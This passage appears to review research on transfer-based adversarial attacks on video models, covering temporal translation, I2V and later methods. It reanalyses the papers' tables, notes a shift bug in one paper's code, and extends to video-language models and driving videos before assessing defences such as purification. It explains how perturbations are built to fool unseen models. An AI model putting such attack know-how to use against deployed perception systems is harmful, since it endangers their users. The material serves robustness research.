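The comparison included four attacks designed to improve transfer between image models. TI blurs the gradient. Diverse Inputs (DI) randomly resizes and pads the input at each step. The scale-invariant method (SIM) optimizes over rescaled copies of the input. The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) gives more weight to gradients that pass through skip connections, which carry a signal around a block of layers.

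The team also combined temporal translation with three image attacks: TI, the Momentum Iterative attack (MI) and the Attention-guided Transfer Attack (ATA). MI carries over gradients from earlier steps. ATA is designed to change the model's attention map, which marks the regions the model relies on to choose a label. Each table cell gives the average success rate.

| Attack | UCF-101, alone | UCF-101, with temporal translation | Kinetics-400, alone | Kinetics-400, with temporal translation |
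|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI, one step | 45.96% | 52.48% | 54.38% | 63.22% |
| MI, ten steps | 33.58% | 44.80% | 40.60% | 63.50% |
| ATA, ten steps | 9.98% | 12.87% | 8.52% | 10.58% |

Temporal translation improved all three attacks on both datasets, but its advantage over TI was modest. If the headline figures describe the one-step version, it beat one-step TI by 2.6 percentage points on UCF-101 and 7.2 on Kinetics-400, while computing 15 gradients instead of one. Wei and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of blurring a single gradient across frames, as TI does across pixels, which would take less computation. ATA did badly throughout. The team attributes this to differences between video models' attention maps, since ATA needs the surrogate and the target to have similar ones.

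The conditions favored transfer. The surrogate and target models used the same labels and training dataset, and both received the same 32 frames. The code saves each altered clip as an array of unrounded numbers, so the targets never received a compressed video file. An attacker targeting a real service would usually have to guess which frames the service samples, and the perturbation would have to survive compression.

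### Shift length, weights and a problem in the code

The team varied the settings with Non-local-101 as the surrogate. As the shift length $L$ rose from 1 to 9, success against SlowFast and TPN increased and then levelled off. Success against Non-local-50, which is closely related to the surrogate, was high throughout. The other results are average success rates.

| Setting | One step | Ten steps |
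|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 65.06% | 49.80% |
| Linear weights | 66.37% | 52.60% |
| Gaussian weights | 66.80% | 51.35% |
| Adjacent shifts | 65.56% | 43.37% |
| Random shifts | 58.06% | 23.25% |
| Remote shifts | 57.31% | 26.81% |

Gaussian weights and adjacent shifts are both default settings, so their rows should report the same attack, but the success rates differ by 1.2 points for one step and 8.0 for ten. Wei and colleagues do not explain the difference, though averaging over different numbers of targets would explain it. With 400 clips per target, the one-step rates match 1,336 successes in 2,000 attacks on five targets (66.80%) and 1,049 in 1,600 attacks on four (65.56%). The ten-step rates likewise match 1,027 successes in 2,000 attacks and 694 in 1,600.

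Subtracting the counts gives success rates of 71.75% for one step and 83.25% for ten against the missing target. That target is almost certainly Non-local-50, because the team describes the rates against that model as high.

This correction changes which weights perform best. The one-step figures for uniform and linear weights are consistent only with an average over four targets, so the comparable Gaussian figure is 65.56%, below the 66.37% for linear weights. Linear weights would then be best for both one step and ten, but the differences are so small that the choice hardly matters.

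The shifting results have a more serious problem, which is that the code moves the gradients back by the wrong distance after random and remote shifts. Remote shifts move the clip by about half its length, unlike the small, adjacent shifts described above. After a remote shift of $|i|+15$ frames, for example, the code moves the gradients back by only $|i|$, which leaves them 15 frames from where they belong. The code's random shifts also differ from the paper's, because they move the whole clip by a random amount instead of sending frames to random positions.

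If this code produced the table, the last two rows show the effect of misplaced gradients and are weak evidence about large shifts. They would also fit poorly with the theory that timing is what matters. With Gaussian weights, about 83% of the total weight would fall on gradients that are nearly all attached to the wrong frames, yet one-step success fell by only 7.5 to 8.3 points. Ten-step success fell far more, so precise alignment seems to matter mainly when the attack takes many steps.

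### Why one step transferred better than ten

One-step attacks generally transferred much better than ten-step ones. Wei and colleagues present this as the reverse of what happens with image models, where iterated attacks such as MI, DI and SIM transfer better than one-step attacks. But these are all improved versions of plain iteration, which usually hurts transfer between image models too.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, which introduced MI, compared the three kinds of attack across 24 pairs of surrogate and target image models. Plain ten-step attacks transferred worse than one-step attacks in 22 of them. MI transferred better than one-step attacks in all 24. It keeps a running total of past gradients,

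$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(f(x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x J(f(x_t),y)\|_1},$$

and steps along the sign of $m_{t+1}$. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total remains, and dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values stops one step with large gradients from dominating. On Inception v4, an image classifier, examples made on Inception v3 succeeded 28.2% of the time with one step, 22.8% with plain iteration and 48.8% with momentum.

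The ten-step momentum attack (MI) reached 40.60% on Kinetics-400, well below one-step TI's 54.38%. Adding temporal translation raised MI to 63.50%, just above the best one-step combination, but on UCF-101 the same attack was about 8 points below the best one-step combination.

Both teams attribute the weakness of iterated attacks to overfitting to the surrogate, and Wei and colleagues suggest that the high dimensionality of video makes this worse. The success rates recovered from the ablation table support the overfitting explanation. Ten steps succeeded more often than one against Non-local-50 (83.25% versus 71.75%) but much less often against the four models of other designs (43.37% versus 65.56%). The extra steps apparently improved the fit to features that the two Non-local models share.

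The size of the perturbation may also matter. A one-step attack moves nearly every pixel value by the full 16 levels. Over ten steps, a pixel value whose gradient changes sign moves back and forth and ends up closer to where it started, so the iterated attack often makes a smaller change within the same budget. Momentum reduces this back-and-forth. Size alone cannot explain why ten steps worked better against Non-local-50, and the team did not compare attacks with equal average changes, so how much size contributes is unknown.

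### The exception of TPN-101

With TPN-101 as the surrogate, temporal translation added little. In the one-step attack on SlowFast-101, it improved on FGSM by less than one percentage point, and TI did better. Wei and colleagues infer that TPN-101 is less sensitive to temporal patterns. This would explain the small gain, because shifting a clip has no effect if the surrogate's loss does not depend on where the clip starts. However, Li, Ni and Pang later trained their own models for *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* and found large gains from temporal translation even with TPN-101 as the surrogate. The Fudan team's result may therefore be due to the particular trained network they used rather than the TPN design.

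## Image-model attacks, newer targets and defences

Temporal translation needs a surrogate trained on video, and in the published tests the surrogate had also learned the target's labels from the same dataset. The same four researchers soon introduced I2V (image to video), which needs neither video training nor shared labels, in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021). I2V alters a clip using only image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The researchers built on evidence from V-BAD, where rough guesses from image models had reduced the number of queries needed to fool a video model. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022.

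### How I2V alters a clip

I2V handles each frame as a separate picture. An image network turns a picture into features, layer by layer, and I2V looks for a small change that makes the features in a middle layer as unlike the original ones as possible. With $g_l$ for the output of layer $l$, the problem for frame $x^i$ is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{g_l(x^i+\delta)\cdot g_l(x^i)}{\|g_l(x^i+\delta)\|\,\|g_l(x^i)\|} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

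The fraction is the cosine between the two sets of features. The attack takes 60 steps with Adam, a standard optimizer, clips the changes to a perturbation budget of 16, and puts the frames back in order. It does not use the clip's label, and could not, because ImageNet's labels do not describe human actions.

I2V attacks layers that output only zeros and positive numbers, so the cosine cannot fall below 0. It reaches 0 only if the attack switches off every feature that was active in the original frame. If the original features are (3, 0, 4), then (0, 5, 0) has a cosine of 0 with them, while (3, 5, 4), which adds a feature and removes none, has a cosine of 0.71. The attack can therefore lower the cosine by suppressing the original features or by adding large new ones.

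Wei and colleagues argue that the attack misleads video models because image and video networks detect similar local patterns, so a change that disrupts one kind of network disrupts the other. Their two supporting measurements are weak, and the attack's success rates are better evidence. They found that averaged features from image and video models had similar directions, but they had picked the image layers that made the similarity largest. They also found that the cosine in the image model and the cosine in a Non-local video model fell together during the attack, with correlations close to 1, but any two quantities that fall steadily over 60 steps will correlate strongly.

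### Results with one image model and with four

The ensemble version of I2V minimizes the sum of the cosines for four image models: AlexNet, ResNet-101, SqueezeNet and VGG-16. The table compares its success rates with those of I2V using only ResNet-101.

| Target model | Kinetics-400, ensemble | Kinetics-400, ResNet-101 | UCF-101, ensemble | UCF-101, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local-50 | 72.25% | 64.50% | 76.23% | 60.39% |
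| Non-local-101 | 65.00% | 56.25% | 71.28% | 71.28% |
| SlowFast-50 | 76.50% | 77.00% | 62.37% | 57.42% |
| SlowFast-101 | 79.75% | 74.75% | 56.43% | 50.49% |
| TPN-50 | 88.00% | 90.25% | 75.24% | 71.28% |
| TPN-101 | 85.75% | 87.25% | 52.47% | 61.38% |
| Average | 77.88% | 75.00% | 65.68% | 62.04% |

The attack's success depends mostly on ResNet-101. The other three image models, used singly, averaged success rates of only 54 to 58% on Kinetics-400 and 36 to 43% on UCF-101. All six targets have three-dimensional ResNets as their backbones, and Wei and colleagues suggest that ResNet-101 does best because its features resemble theirs. Similarity may also explain V-BAD's results, since it gained most against a target closely related to its image models.

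### Is I2V better than temporal translation?

The I2V averages are far higher than temporal translation's 61.56% on Kinetics-400 and 48.60% on UCF-101, but the attacks were run under different conditions. The I2V figures come from attacking four surrogates together over 60 steps. Temporal translation used one surrogate at a time and, judging by the figures, a single step. The choice of targets probably matters less. If temporal translation's averages cover only targets of a different design from the surrogate, each of the six models counts twice, so the mix of targets is the same as in I2V's average.

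Averaged over its four single-model versions, I2V reaches 60.7% on Kinetics-400 and 44.8% on UCF-101, slightly below temporal translation on both. Most of I2V's apparent lead therefore comes from using ResNet-101 or an ensemble that includes it. Even so, it is a considerable result that image models anyone can download roughly match a video surrogate.

Wei and colleagues ran their own comparison of the I2V ensemble with ten attacks built on video models, including temporal translation. They gave the video-model attacks an extra fine-tuning stage, which enlarges the disturbance in the surrogate's features, and counted only target models with a different architecture from the surrogate's. The I2V ensemble outperformed the video-model attacks by a large margin on both UCF-101 and Kinetics-400 when those attacks used Non-local-101 or SlowFast-101 as the surrogate. It did worse than they did on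 Kinetics-400 when they used TPN-101. The team attributes this to Kinetics-400 containing more motion than UCF-101, and to TPN-101 capturing motion that image models miss.

A later test casts doubt on that explanation. In *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos*, Wang, Guo and Wang (2023) ran two fine-tuned attacks from TPN-101, which succeeded 81.06% and 82.63% of the time on Kinetics-400. I2V reached 81.69% with a different image model, DenseNet-121. That rate equals 1,307 successes in 1,600 attacks, which fits four targets with 400 clips each, so it seems to cover the same Non-local and SlowFast models. The original ensemble averages 73.4% on those models. A better image model therefore closed nearly all of the gap without using any information about motion.

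### The extension and the generator

In 2024 the four researchers published an extended version, *Adaptive Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, with a modified attack, I2V-MF, and an adaptive ensemble. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, I2V-MF averages 63.0% over the six Kinetics-400 targets, against 60.7% for I2V. For I2V-MF on UCF-101, Li and colleagues report the same pair of numbers for SlowFast and TPN, which looks like a copying error.

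GCMA, which members of the group published in 2023, trains a generator on ImageNet pictures to produce perturbations that fool video models. The trained generator outputs perturbations directly, without optimizing one for each frame. According to *ReToMe-VA* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), GCMA makes up for the lack of video in its training by adding random motion to the pictures and using a loss that encourages consistency over time.

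### What later tests found

Both attacks remain effective on the models for which the group designed them. Wang and colleagues, at Beihang University, ran the released I2V code and got ensemble averages of 78.83% on Kinetics-400 and 68.16% on UCF-101, slightly above the original figures. Individual results differed more from the originals. The rate against TPN-101 on UCF-101 rose from 52.47% to 61.39%, which shows how much results on 101 clips can vary.

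Li and colleagues, at Hangzhou Dianzi University, retested temporal translation with a budget of 16. Over the 12 pairings of a surrogate with a target of another design, their results average 62.8% on Kinetics-400 and 48.8% on UCF-101, both within about a point of the original figures. Their own attack, BMTC, averages 75.7% and 66.3% on the same pairings. (They also list I2V, but those numbers are averages of the original results and not a new test.)

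Newer video models often use transformers, which combine information from all parts of a clip through attention. Two tests of temporal translation gave sharply different results on four of these models. Li and colleagues used the ResNet-101 versions of Non-local, SlowFast and TPN as surrogates, while Gao and colleagues, from the Fudan group, used Slow-50 and TPN-50. Both took their clips from Kinetics-400.

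| Target transformer | Temporal translation, Li and colleagues | Temporal translation, Gao and colleagues | Adaptive I2V-MF ensemble, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTN | 46.75 to 51.25% | 4.75 to 5.50% | 54.00% |
| TimeSformer | 37.75 to 45.50% | 6.75 to 8.25% | 43.75% |
| Motionformer | 36.25 to 44.00% | 2.25 to 3.50% | 39.50% |
| Video Swin | 32.25 to 41.50% | 8.25 to 10.75% | 55.50% |

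In the Fudan test, the same altered clips fooled other convolutional models 52 to 97% of the time, so the attack itself was working. The choice of surrogate and the number of steps may each explain part of the gap. Ten-step attacks transfer less well between designs, but neither paper specifies which version of temporal translation was used. Gao and colleagues also do not state the budget they gave it. Until someone settles this, temporal translation's success rate against transformers could be anywhere from negligible to about half.

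Gao and colleagues propose ReToMe-VA, an attack that uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to redraw each frame, with no limit on how much each pixel can change. Built on Slow-50, it fooled the four transformers on 25 to 40% of clips. They justify dropping the per-pixel limit by arguing that attacks with one leave visible changes, although the group's earlier papers had called such changes imperceptible.

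### Two objections

Li and colleagues object that attacks such as temporal translation work only if the surrogate and the target have similar boundaries between classes. That is true of every transfer-based attack, including BMTC. BMTC mixes each frame with a background from another action class, such as the sea from a surfing video, and then takes ordinary PGD steps on the surrogate. Unlike temporal translation, it also uses feedback from target models. The component that chooses the backgrounds learns by trial and error, and its reward depends partly on how well the mixed clips fool three of these models. BMTC's lead therefore comes from both a better method and this feedback.

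The other objection is that I2V treats a video as an unordered set of images. Wang and colleagues make this point, and Gao and colleagues repeat it. Shuffling the frames would indeed leave each frame's perturbation unchanged, but does ignoring their order make the attack much weaker?

Wang and colleagues' own remedy suggests that ignoring frame order lowers attack success only a little. One part of the remedy optimizes the perturbation on blends of two frames, and the other makes neighbouring altered frames less alike. Averaged over four image models on Kinetics-400, blending alone raised success by 4.9 percentage points and the neighbour term alone by 1.2. On UCF-101 the gains were 4.4 and 3.1 points. Blending brought the larger gain even though it pairs frames at random and so ignores order, as I2V does.

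### Video-language models

Since 2025 several teams have turned to video-language models, which take a video and answer questions about it in text. In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build directly on I2V and compare their attack with it. They replace the image classifier with BLIP-2, a model that links images to text, and also push the picture's features away from captions that contain the correct answers. They tested the attack on four open models, Chat-UniVi, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, with a budget of 16. An attack succeeded if the model gave a wrong answer, as judged by GPT-4o mini, to a question it had previously answered correctly.

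| Average over four models | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, I2V | 35.80% | 30.17% |
| Success rate, new attack | 57.98% | 60.76% |
| Accuracy on original clips | 56.0% | 34.8% |
| Accuracy after I2V | 47.8% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy after new attack | 26.8% | 19.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 58.26% for the new attack on MSRVTT-QA, which does not match its detailed results.)

I2V had a 30% success rate on MSRVTT-QA, but overall accuracy fell by only about two points, so the models must have gone from wrong to right on many other questions. An older attack had a 32.5% success rate on Video-LLaMA but slightly raised its accuracy. Much of the success rate therefore reflects unstable answers or unstable judging. Measured by accuracy, I2V barely transfers to these models on MSRVTT-QA and does moderate damage on MSVD-QA, while the new attack does serious damage on both.

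In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) cite temporal translation but do not test it. They object that most transfer-based attacks assume a surrogate trained for the target's own task, with the same dataset and labels. This fairly describes the temporal translation experiments, but it fits I2V much less well because I2V needs neither a video model nor the task's labels.

Their attack, TVA, works on public encoders, which turn frames into features and form part of many larger models. With the encoder SigLIP as the surrogate and a budget of 16, TVA changed 48.8% of correct answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% from GPT-5 mini, both since superseded. The questions came from the action recognition part of SEEDBench and covered at most 100 videos. Lu and colleagues give no results for other attacks on these two commercial models, so it is unclear how much TVA improves on a standard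 method against them. On the open model LLaVA-NeXT, at half the budget, TVA averaged 61.4% over three tasks, compared with 59.1% for the much older momentum attack.

The most recent of these studies, *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026), concerns driving videos. It cites temporal translation and I2V but compares its attack only with PGD and FGSM. On the BDD100K dataset, the attack succeeded on 71% of videos with Video-LLaVA, 84.2% with Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2% with Dolphins, a model specialized for driving. On nuScenes, the rates were 83%, 96.5% and 47.1%.

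These rates are weak evidence about safety on the road. An attack counts as successful if the descriptions before and after it share fewer than half their words, so a harmless paraphrase can qualify. In one example that Bin Jahlan and colleagues count as a success, Dolphins described a car moving forward and stopping, then, after the attack, a car driving forward. The researchers questioned the models only once about each version of a video, so it is unclear how much two descriptions of the same unaltered video would differ. The first stage of the attack also had a budget of 32, twice the usual amount.

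### Defences

In the temporal translation paper, the Fudan team suggested that defenders could check whether perturbations are consistent over time. However, a defender has only the altered clip and must first estimate the original. An attacker can also make the perturbation consistent, as Huang and colleagues' attack does by optimizing it for one frame and copying it to the frames that follow.

Gao and colleagues tested temporal translation against five defences taken from image research. They generated the adversarial clips on Slow-50 and averaged the attack's success rate over eight other models.

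| Defence | Temporal translation | ReToMe-VA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.91% | 54.59% |
| Denoising network (HGD) | 37.69% | 53.41% |
| Random resizing and padding | 29.47% | 50.97% |
| JPEG compression | 31.69% | 52.72% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 38.56% | 54.56% |
| Diffusion purification (DiffPure) | 12.59% | 40.97% |

JPEG compression stopped only about a quarter of successful temporal translation attacks. This partly addresses the concern that compression would remove the attack's finely tuned changes, but video formats also compress across frames, which JPEG does not.

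DiffPure was far more effective. It adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. The process can also damage the picture. For one weak attack that altered colours, DiffPure raised the success rate from 7.5% to 20.7%. Some of the 12.59% success rate that remains for temporal translation may therefore come from mistakes the defence caused. The clips were also made without knowledge of the defence, and an attacker who expected purification could prepare for it.

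Purification designed for video is newer. *VideoPure* (2025) presents the first diffusion-based framework of this kind, on the grounds that image methods are less accurate and slower when applied to video. Its evaluation includes adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. *FMVP* (2026) uses flow matching, a related way of training generative models, and compares its method with DiffPure and several other defences on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. Its main target models are C3D and I3D, which include one of V-BAD's targets but none of the six models from the temporal translation experiments.

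*FMVP* also measures robustness differently from Gao and colleagues. Its robust accuracy is the share of successfully attacked clips that the model labels correctly again after purification, while Gao and colleagues count errors among all clips, including any that the defence introduces. *FMVP* reports accuracy on unaltered clips separately, and a defender would need both numbers to judge whether purification is worth using.
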